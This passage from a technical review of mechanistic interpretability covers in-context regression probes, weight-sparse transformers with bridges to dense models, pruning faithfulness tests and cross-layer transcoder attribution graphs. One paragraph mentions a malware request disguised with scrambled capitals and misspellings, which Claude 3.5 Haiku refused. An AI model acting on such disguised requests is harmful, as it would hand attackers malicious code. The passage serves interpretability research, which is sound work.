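Gradient descent and faster methods all eventually reach the least-squares solution, so matching that solution does not show which method a network uses. To look for evidence of the method, Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from the activations. The probes could recover the sum Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ from about layer 7 and the regression weights from about layer 12. Both of their hand-built algorithms would compute these quantities in that order. But linear probes did worse than nonlinear ones, even though the hand-built networks store these quantities linearly. Probes can also recover information that a network does not use.

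Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, instead compared how fast the predictions improve from layer to layer. They took a 12-layer transformer, trained a separate linear output for each layer, and looked for the number of steps at which a known algorithm gave the most similar errors. One of the algorithms was an iterative form of Newton's method, which estimates the inverse of the matrix S = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ by repeating

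M ← 2M − MSM

and multiplies the result by Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ to get the weights. In the example with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), S is 5 and Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ is 10. The table compares the successive estimates of the weight, whose correct value is 2, when M starts at 0.1 and gradient descent uses a factor of 0.1:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 1.75 | 1.875 |
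| 4th | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 5th | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. If the error is measured as a fraction of the correct value, Newton's method squares it at each step, so it falls from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/16 and so on. Newton's method is a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer of the transformer improved the predictions about as much as three iterations of Newton's method. Some layers improved them as much as hundreds of steps of gradient descent. Fu and colleagues also tested inputs whose variance was 100 times as large in some directions as in others, which slows gradient descent. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps.

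These results rule out one plain gradient step per layer in this network, but they do not show that it uses Newton's method. Fu and colleagues claim only that it approximates some second-order method, since another such method matched the network similarly well. They also built a transformer by hand that uses one layer for each Newton iteration, plus eight more. The trained network made about three iterations' worth of progress per layer, so it must work differently from the hand-built one.

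Part of the disagreement is about what to call the algorithms. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues had presented as a variant of gradient descent, can converge as fast as a second-order method. Other work extends the hand-built networks to new tasks. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that transformers with linear attention and ReLU layers can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, a standard way to classify examples.

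### Objections from language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that none of this shows how language models work. In the regression experiments, researchers train a network on prompts that contain only examples of the kind of task they later test. Language models train on ordinary text, which seldom has this form, and learn to use examples without explicit training.

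Shen and colleagues also doubt that a language model's weights could resemble the construction. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in two of the hand-built matrices would have to be zero, but the real matrices contain far fewer values near zero. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a language model may represent the inputs and answers along directions that involve many coordinates. Rotating the coordinates in this way replaces zeros in the matrices with other numbers without changing the computation. A more serious problem is that the factor η/N depends on the number of examples, and the construction does not explain how a model would adjust it.

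Shen and colleagues' main behavioural argument is about the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a set of examples averages over them, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples with gradient descent and two common variants that can be sensitive to order. The probabilities varied much more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them. The same was true of GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

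Order sensitivity rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but it does not rule out a mechanism similar to the hand-built layers. In a language model, each example can draw only on itself and earlier examples. When two hand-built layers have this restriction, their predictions also depend on order. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 5), a factor of 0.1 and a query of 3, they predict 5.70, or 5.64 if the pairs are swapped. This difference is small, so it does not show that such layers could be as sensitive to order as LLaMA.

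Shen and colleagues then compared prompting with fine-tuning on four language tasks, using one to eight examples. Prompting was usually more accurate, and the two methods favoured different tokens. The ten most likely tokens overlapped less between a prompted and a fine-tuned model than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36 to 49 per cent. Fine-tuning on 512 gave 65 to 75 per cent, comparable to prompting with far fewer examples. With a single example, at least one version of fine-tuning matched the accuracy of prompting on each task, but the version varied between tasks, and the output probabilities still differed.

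These experiments are strong evidence against the 2023 proposal by Dai and others that prompting has the same effect as fine-tuning the language model. They test the hand-built layer less directly, because that layer changes the weights of a small linear model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning one matrix in a single layer, and again found a gap between fine-tuning and prompting. But they could not search every part of the model that might play this role, and they acknowledge that the claim might still hold for certain tasks or numbers of examples.

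### Later results

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) used a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to re-examine the similarity scores behind the claim by Dai and others. One problem with the comparison is that fine-tuning changes each layer using gradients from later layers, whereas a model processing a prompt passes information only from earlier layers to later ones. A version of gradient descent with the same restriction matched in-context learning better on most datasets. But with modified similarity scores, both versions of gradient descent matched it poorly.

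Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, take a different approach that applies to a layer of attention followed by an MLP layer. They prove that adding context to the prompt has the same effect on the output as leaving the context out and changing the MLP weights. A simplified case shows why. Let a be the vector that reaches the MLP layer without the context, a′ the vector with it, and W the first MLP matrix. Then

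Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

because aᵀa = |a|², so that ΔW a = W(a′ − a). Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the theorem to every position in the text, to later layers and to layer normalisation. They checked it on simple regression tasks and leave tests on large models to future work.

The simplified equation holds for any weights, including random ones, as long as a is not zero. It describes the effect of the context as a change in weights, but it does not show that this change reduces the error on the examples, as a gradient step is meant to. That has to be tested separately for each model.

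*High-Dimensional Statistics* (May 2026) described the idea that each layer performs one gradient step as a "still-debated hypothesis". To test it directly in a language model, researchers could look for the quantities that the construction computes, such as each example's remaining error. They could then patch these quantities and check whether the answer changes by the amount expected from a gradient step, much as researchers used patching to identify function-vector heads.

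## Sparse transformers linked to dense ones

The hand-built attention layer has a known mechanism, but nothing connects it to any particular language model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build such a connection in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers with almost all weights set to zero and worked out how these models perform a few simple tasks. They then trained further sparse models alongside an ordinary "dense" transformer, with learned maps called bridges that translate between sparse and dense activations.

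An explanation of the dense model then depends on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a small circuit describes what the sparse model does, and the second is that the sparse model works in the same way as the dense one.

### Training with few connections

The sparse models follow the design of GPT-2, typically with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code written by GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and kept fewer over the first half of training, until as few as 1 in 1,000 remained. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

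The sparsity is meant to discourage superposition. A neuron has thousands of connections in a dense network but only a few dozen in the sparse models, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers. The model therefore can't easily spread one concept over many channels. The sparse models also include a full table of token pairs, like the one in a transformer with no layers. Its scores are added directly to the output, so the few remaining weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

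One of the researchers explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* how setting weights to zero differs from making features active only occasionally, as a sparse autoencoder does. Zero weights limit the connections between features, if we treat neurons and channels as the features, and rule out interference weights. The researcher considers having to train a new model a drawback, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

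### Isolating a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that still performs it well. They treat the model as a graph in which each node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

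The pruning program gives every node a switch. A node whose switch is off stays fixed at its average activation over the training data, for all prompts and positions. The program adjusts the switches by an approximate form of gradient descent to reduce both errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. The target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

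The sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both.

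A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues interpreted three by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these three are probably easier to understand than most.

### Closing a string

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model's vocabulary has separate tokens for an opening bracket followed by a double mark, `("`, and one followed by a single mark, `('`.

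Two neurons in the first MLP layer process this opening token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to attend to the opening mark, copies the mark's type from the second, and raises the score of the matching closing token.

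Take the text `print("hello world`, and suppose that the detector contributes 6 to the attention score and that all other scores are zero:

| Token | Detector | Type of mark | Attention weight | Value moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| `("` | 1 | +1 | 0.993 | +0.99 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| `world` | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |

The total is +0.99, so the model closes the string with a double mark. An opening single mark would make the total −0.99. An induction head needs a record of the previous token to find the right position, but here the opening token contains all the information needed.

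The explanation assumes that the current token makes the same contribution to the attention score everywhere. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing that contribution at a constant across all the training data, which raised the loss by 0.000026. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so a constant preserves about four fifths of the contribution's benefit.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout ordinary code, but others also respond to unrelated things.

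### Counting brackets and a predicted failure

In another task, the model has to close a flat list, such as `[1, 2`, with one bracket and a nested list, such as `[[1, 2`, with two. Each opening bracket activates three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 attends about equally to all the tokens so far, so it averages this bracket signal and writes the result to a single channel as a measure of depth.

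A head in layer 4 uses the depth to detect nested lists. The head has an attention sink, a constant that absorbs its attention when all other attention scores are low. In a nested list, the depth signal is strong enough to draw attention away from the sink, so the head raises the score of the double bracket.

Because the circuit takes an average, it should fail in predictable ways. The table shows an invented example in which the model predicts two brackets if the average exceeds 0.15:

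| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two unmatched brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues observed both kinds of error in the unpruned model. Its failures on long lists closely tracked the activation of the depth channel. This is better evidence for the circuit than the pruning scores, because the researchers used the circuit to predict errors that they then found in the unpruned model.

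Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may take an average too. But the test compared only outputs, and any mechanism whose bracket signal weakens with length would fail the same way.

The simplest version of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. Gao and colleagues obtained it by removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two activations to compensate, which the pruning program cannot do. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, though they consider it harmless here. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task.

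The last of the three circuits tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the position in its definition that shows its type. When the name appears again, a later head matches it with that copy and retrieves the type, much as an induction head would.

### Bridges between two models

Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting largely the same tokens. Their errors correlate about as strongly as those of dense models trained from different random starting points. But similar errors are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and two separately trained models have no common channels to compare directly. The bridges are meant to translate between the two models' channels.

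There is one bridge before every attention or MLP sublayer, which makes eight in a model with four layers. Let D be the dense model's residual stream at one of these points, and S the sparse model's residual stream at the same place. The bridge there has two parts:

S ≈ f(D)
D ≈ g(S)

The encoder f multiplies D by a matrix and sets all but the largest results to zero. The decoder g is a plain matrix. Together they have the form of a sparse autoencoder, except that the hidden layer has to match the activations of another working model.

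Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model and the bridges together to match a dense model that they had already trained. Besides the usual loss for predicting the next token, they used three loss terms, each summed over all the bridges:

| Loss term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Translation error | The squared differences between f(D) and S and between g(S) and D, relative to the size of the activations |
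| Dense to sparse | How much the output changes when the dense model runs up to the bridge and the sparse model does the rest |
| Sparse to dense | How much the output differs from the dense model's when the sparse model runs up to the bridge and the dense model does the rest |

The last two terms compare the probabilities that the hybrid and the dense model give to every possible next token. They matter because a translation can be numerically close and still lose a small signal that later layers depend on. Choosing one model or the other for each of the eight sublayers gives 256 combinations. Training covers only hybrids that switch once, which Gao and colleagues regard as an approximation to training on all of them.

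### Steering the dense model

If the bridges work, a change to one meaningful channel in the sparse model should translate into a meaningful change in the dense one. Gao and colleagues tested this on a dense model with four layers. They first chose a node from a sparse circuit that was important for the task and seemed to represent a particular feature. They then measured its activation s on the actual prompt and its activation s′ on a prompt that required the other answer, and changed the dense model's activations by

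α (s′ − s) r

Here r is the channel's row of the bridge, rescaled because the two models' activations differ in size. The strength α ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference).

In one experiment, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. At the input to the last attention layer, the researchers moved the channel for quotation mark type towards its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

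The other experiment was about line endings. In Python, `while True` must be followed by a colon and `return True` by a new line. The researchers found a channel that was strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which all need a colon. They gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and moved the channel towards its value for `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues conclude that they changed only part of the dense model's representation of how the line should end.

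These experiments show that the bridges can locate directions in the dense model that affect its answers as expected. They do not show that the dense model calculates these features in the same steps as the sparse one. For the quotation marks, this could be tested by also translating changes to the detector and checking whether the dense model stops attending to the opening mark. The evidence also covers only two tasks, one dense model and nodes that the researchers picked by hand. The researchers describe their work on bridges as preliminary.

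### Cost and other limits

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros interfere with that. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that handle such blocks are about 16 times as fast as everything else on the chip combined. Gao and colleagues think better software would help but doubt that sparse models will ever match the efficiency of dense ones.

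They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues list this and the cost of training as remaining limits. In the more complex circuits, a concept is often still spread across several nodes that also serve other tasks. Some nodes, such as the depth channel, carry information in how active they are, so knowing when they are active is not enough to explain what they do.

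Gao and colleagues hope that sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 would reveal circuits that researchers could look for in the most capable models. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model on one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, instead of on everything a large model does.

### Testing the pruned circuits

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, requires the result to stay the same when an irrelevant node takes any value it has in ordinary text. In early experiments, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass.

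In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication with models trained on short English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two pronoun tasks. One was choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and the other was a harder task with two names. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not describe what the models were doing.

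One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Nothing in training should have taught the model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently create a behaviour by removing the right nodes, so a small, accurate circuit does not show that the original model was using it.

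The replication also compared nodes before and after pruning. One node was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the pruned circuit. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In the circuit for "he" and "she", an attention head that had attended strongly to the name attended equally to every token after pruning. The circuit still worked because the head moved the values of nodes that were active almost only on names. Someone who studied the circuit would therefore miss how the original model finds the name.

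The harder pronoun task showed that such differences can change a circuit's predictions. In a prompt like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model has to continue with "him", which refers to Leo. The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender.

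The original model was right on 89 per cent of the mixed prompts and 81 per cent of the same-gender ones, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender rule. The researcher pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

One possible cause is the rescaling step before the output. Pruning leaves fewer contributions in the residual stream, and the rescaling then amplifies them, so a few nodes that originally supplied a small part of the signal can appear to supply all of it. When the researcher kept the rescaling at its original strength, the circuits became much larger. On the harder pronoun task, they generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so this is not a complete solution.

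These results apply less directly to the circuits for Python code. In the replication, the researcher set deleted nodes to zero because this usually produced smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, would have been more faithful, though the simple pronoun task then required about 100 nodes. The unpruned model's errors also independently support the circuit for counting brackets. The researcher blamed the pruning method and concluded that the results showed little about sparse training.

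Another researcher, who had seen similar problems elsewhere, suggested that a better test would be to delete random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once, or subsets that an adversary chooses to make the circuit fail. If two nodes outside the circuit add 4 and −4 to the score of the right answer, deleting both changes nothing and the circuit passes, but deleting only one reveals its large effect. The adversary should have to use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit noise to break even a faithful circuit.

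### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested without pruning whether a short description could identify where in ordinary text a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each selecting certain positions in a text.

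To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except at the positions the function selected. With a good function, keeping the weight at those positions should undo at least 75 per cent of the increase in loss caused by removing it everywhere, while keeping it only at the other positions should undo at most 25 per cent. They excluded functions that selected more than half of all positions, since these could pass by being broad. For one weight in the Python model, the successful description was the words "import" and "from".

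They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of two sparse and two dense models and tested the best function for each on new text. The table shows the percentage of weights that passed a single test and the percentage that passed reliably across ten further samples:

| Model | Passed one test | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
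| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models, which matches neither column. The rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions. But sparse models outperformed dense ones in every version of the test, and their advantage was proportionally larger under the stricter criterion.

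This supports sparse training without relying on pruned circuits. But describing where a weight matters does not explain what it computes there, and most of the weights had no reliable description. Some may need a richer description. For a weight in the quotation-mark circuit, functions that used only the current token failed because the same mark can open or close a string, but a function that could look back eight tokens passed.

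### Comparing sparse and dense circuits

The link from sparse to dense models has been tested less. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers of the same design, with different shares of their weights set to zero, to predict the next step of a simple logical proof. They extracted circuits from a dense model and from one with 75 per cent zeros, listed the ten most important items in each, and divided the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists.

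For groups of connections of the same type, the overlap was 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance. For attention heads, it was 0.666 (about eight shared heads out of ten) when the program broke ties in both models by choosing the lowest-numbered head. Many heads had equal scores, and when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

The apparent agreement between heads therefore came mostly from how the heads were numbered. The low overlap isn't strong evidence that the models use different algorithms either, because separately trained models can put the same operation in different heads or layers. In an example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, both models followed roughly the same route from attention to MLP layers but used different components. Their models were far less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues and had no bridges, which might have revealed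 whether different components performed the same operation.

### Sparse factors of a dense model

OpenAI names two ways to avoid the cost of sparse training: making it more efficient, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, pursue the second idea. They replace each weight matrix W of a dense model with the product of two matrices that contain mostly zeros:

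W ≈ AB

Replacing a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, creates a layer of intermediate units between W's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can ablate it as they would a neuron. A program chooses A and B so that their product gives nearly the same results as W on activations from ordinary text.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the layers of GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers. The small errors accumulated, leaving a loss of 3.90, so they trained the remaining nonzero values further. They compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights:

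| Method | Training text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors, with further training | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from the start | 2,884 million tokens | 3.45 |

On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two models were of similar quality for their size. On the other two, ablating the circuits made of sparse factors reduced performance, as expected, but ablating those of the model trained from the start had almost no effect or even improved performance. When Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters, their circuits also needed fewer connections than those from transcoders.

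The method begins with the dense model's own weights, so it needs no bridge. But the further training rewarded correct predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2, so the adjusted model may have moved away from the original's computations. Both models in the comparison kept about a third of their weights, compared with as few as 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. Yan and colleagues measured circuits mainly by size and the effects of ablation, and examined the meaning of only six units in one circuit. Four of the six seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, as expected for a task about comparing numbers. The same matrix can be split into sparse factors in many ways, so Yan and colleagues caution against treating the circuits as unique or complete explanations.

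## Substitute models built from a language model's own layers

Yan and colleagues approximated a dense model's weight matrices with sparse factors. Transcoders also start from an existing model, but they approximate the outputs of its MLP layers rather than their weights. Researchers train a transcoder to reproduce a layer's output with only a few active features, then replace the layer with it and study the resulting network. They understand this reference network only partly. Many of its features can be interpreted, but its attention heads are unchanged from the original model.

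### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use a network with one wide hidden layer. From the input x of an MLP layer, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A row of W_enc, the feature's encoder vector, determines how active it is. A column of W_dec, its decoder vector, is what the feature adds to the output. Training minimises

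|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term measures the error in imitating the layer, and the second penalises activity. The loss has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's, but a transcoder describes how a layer turns inputs into outputs rather than what a set of activations contains.

Transcoders make it easier to connect features in different layers. In the original model, a signal from one feature to another may pass through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the strength of the connection changes with every input. Between two transcoder features at the same position in the text, the direct contribution of the earlier feature s to the later feature t is

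z_s (d_s · e_t)

where d_s is the decoder vector of s and e_t is the encoder vector of t. Only z_s depends on the text. The dot product is a virtual weight, like those in the one-layer model of Turner and colleagues.

The same calculation gives the effect of every token in the vocabulary on a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the strongest effect included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects Polish surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

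### Features that write to later layers

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained such transcoders at Anthropic. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features and the imitated MLP output are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)
ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

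JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for each feature i:

λ tanh(c · |W_dec,i| · aᵢ)

Here |W_dec,i| is the length of the vector made by joining all of the feature's decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for strongly active features is close to a count of them.

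A cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers because language models often amplify the same signal repeatedly. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a seven-step chain made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1, which shortened the average path between the prompt and the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

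The shorter graph may also omit steps that the original model performs. With ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also has this interaction, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents the model's mechanism.

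They trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Remaining error in the MLP outputs | 11.5% | 21.7% |

### The replacement model and its local version

A replacement model uses the transcoder's outputs in place of every MLP layer's outputs, while its attention heads run as usual. Small errors accumulate because each transcoder layer learned from the original model's activations but now receives activations that earlier errors have altered.

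The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. These were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 98.7 per cent using ordinary transcoders on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, but their prompts followed fixed templates. The two figures therefore don't show which kind of transcoder is better.

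To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns and the scaling factors it uses for normalization. At each layer and position, they also add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's as an error term. Every activation and output score then matches the original's exactly.

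The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always returned zero would also produce a match, because the error terms would supply the entire MLP output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 5 on one prompt and the transcoder gives 4, so the error term is 1. If the layer outputs 2 on another prompt and the transcoder gives 3, adding the old error term gives 4, which is further from the correct output than 3 was.

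### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Each edge gives one node's direct contribution to another. Because the attention patterns and rescaling factors are fixed, the contributions to a feature add together, and their sum determines whether the feature exceeds its threshold.

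In one example, the 18-layer model completes the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a separate path for each of the last three words. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate other features that promote answers with a D at the start, an A in the middle and a G at the end, respectively. All three paths raise the score of "DAG", partly through a feature for that token. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that it already contains the N.

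The complete graph is too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A program removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80 per cent of the influence. The researchers then group similar features by hand. In the acronym example, they group three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. The paper's clear diagrams therefore depend partly on human judgement about which differences to ignore.

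### What the graphs leave unexplained

The local replacement model mixes parts that people can interpret with parts that it takes over from the original unexplained:

| Part | Where it comes from | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Training to imitate the MLP layers | What activated them and what they promoted |
| Attention patterns | Copied from the original | What information moved, but not why the heads attended there |
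| Error terms | The difference from the real MLP output | Their effect on later features, but not their causes or meaning |

The graphs leave out why the model attends to particular tokens, which can be the most important part of the explanation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph for Haiku links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the step that the two-layer transformer with induction heads explains. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

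Error terms can also hide the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled capital letters and misspellings, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. In one example graph for ordinary text, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and the rest came from error terms. With ordinary transcoders, 37 per cent came from the tokens of the same prompt.

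The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model answered a question, researchers need to know what turned these features off, so they have to add the features to the graph by hand.

### Testing the graphs by intervention

A graph describes the substitute model, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the graph as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it there. In the acronym example, they took one word at a time and set its features to the negative of their usual activations. This weakened the features for that word's initial, and changing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected the features for "DA", as the graph implied.

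In a broader test with 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much each later feature changed. The ranking of these effects correlated at 0.72 with the ranking the graphs predicted, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This correlation covers only the size of the effects, not their sign.

Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the researchers held the original model's attention patterns fixed during these experiments. The direct effect of one feature on another then follows almost entirely from their vectors, so only the indirect effects really test the graph. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layers where the change had the strongest effect.

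A stricter test compared how the original model and the local replacement responded to the same small change. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). The differences grew considerably over further layers, and larger transcoders did slightly worse. The graphs are therefore better evidence about short chains of features than about long ones.

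### A repeated example in the absolute-value model

Nobody knows the correct graph for Haiku, so Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a network whose mechanism was known. The network computes the absolute value of each number in a list with the two-neuron formula given earlier, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Most numbers in the training data were zero, and the others were random values between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the neurons in the formula.

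Olah then made one input p appear repeatedly. It had a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros elsewhere. When p made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder developed an extra feature of the form

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, this feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on p and outputs all three ones by itself. The features for the three separate numbers had shifted so that they were inactive on p. The original network uses three active neurons on p, while the transcoder uses one active feature, which reduces the sparsity penalty.

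The two mechanisms agree on p but differ in what causes what. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the original network lowers only its first output:

| Input | Original network | Extra feature alone |
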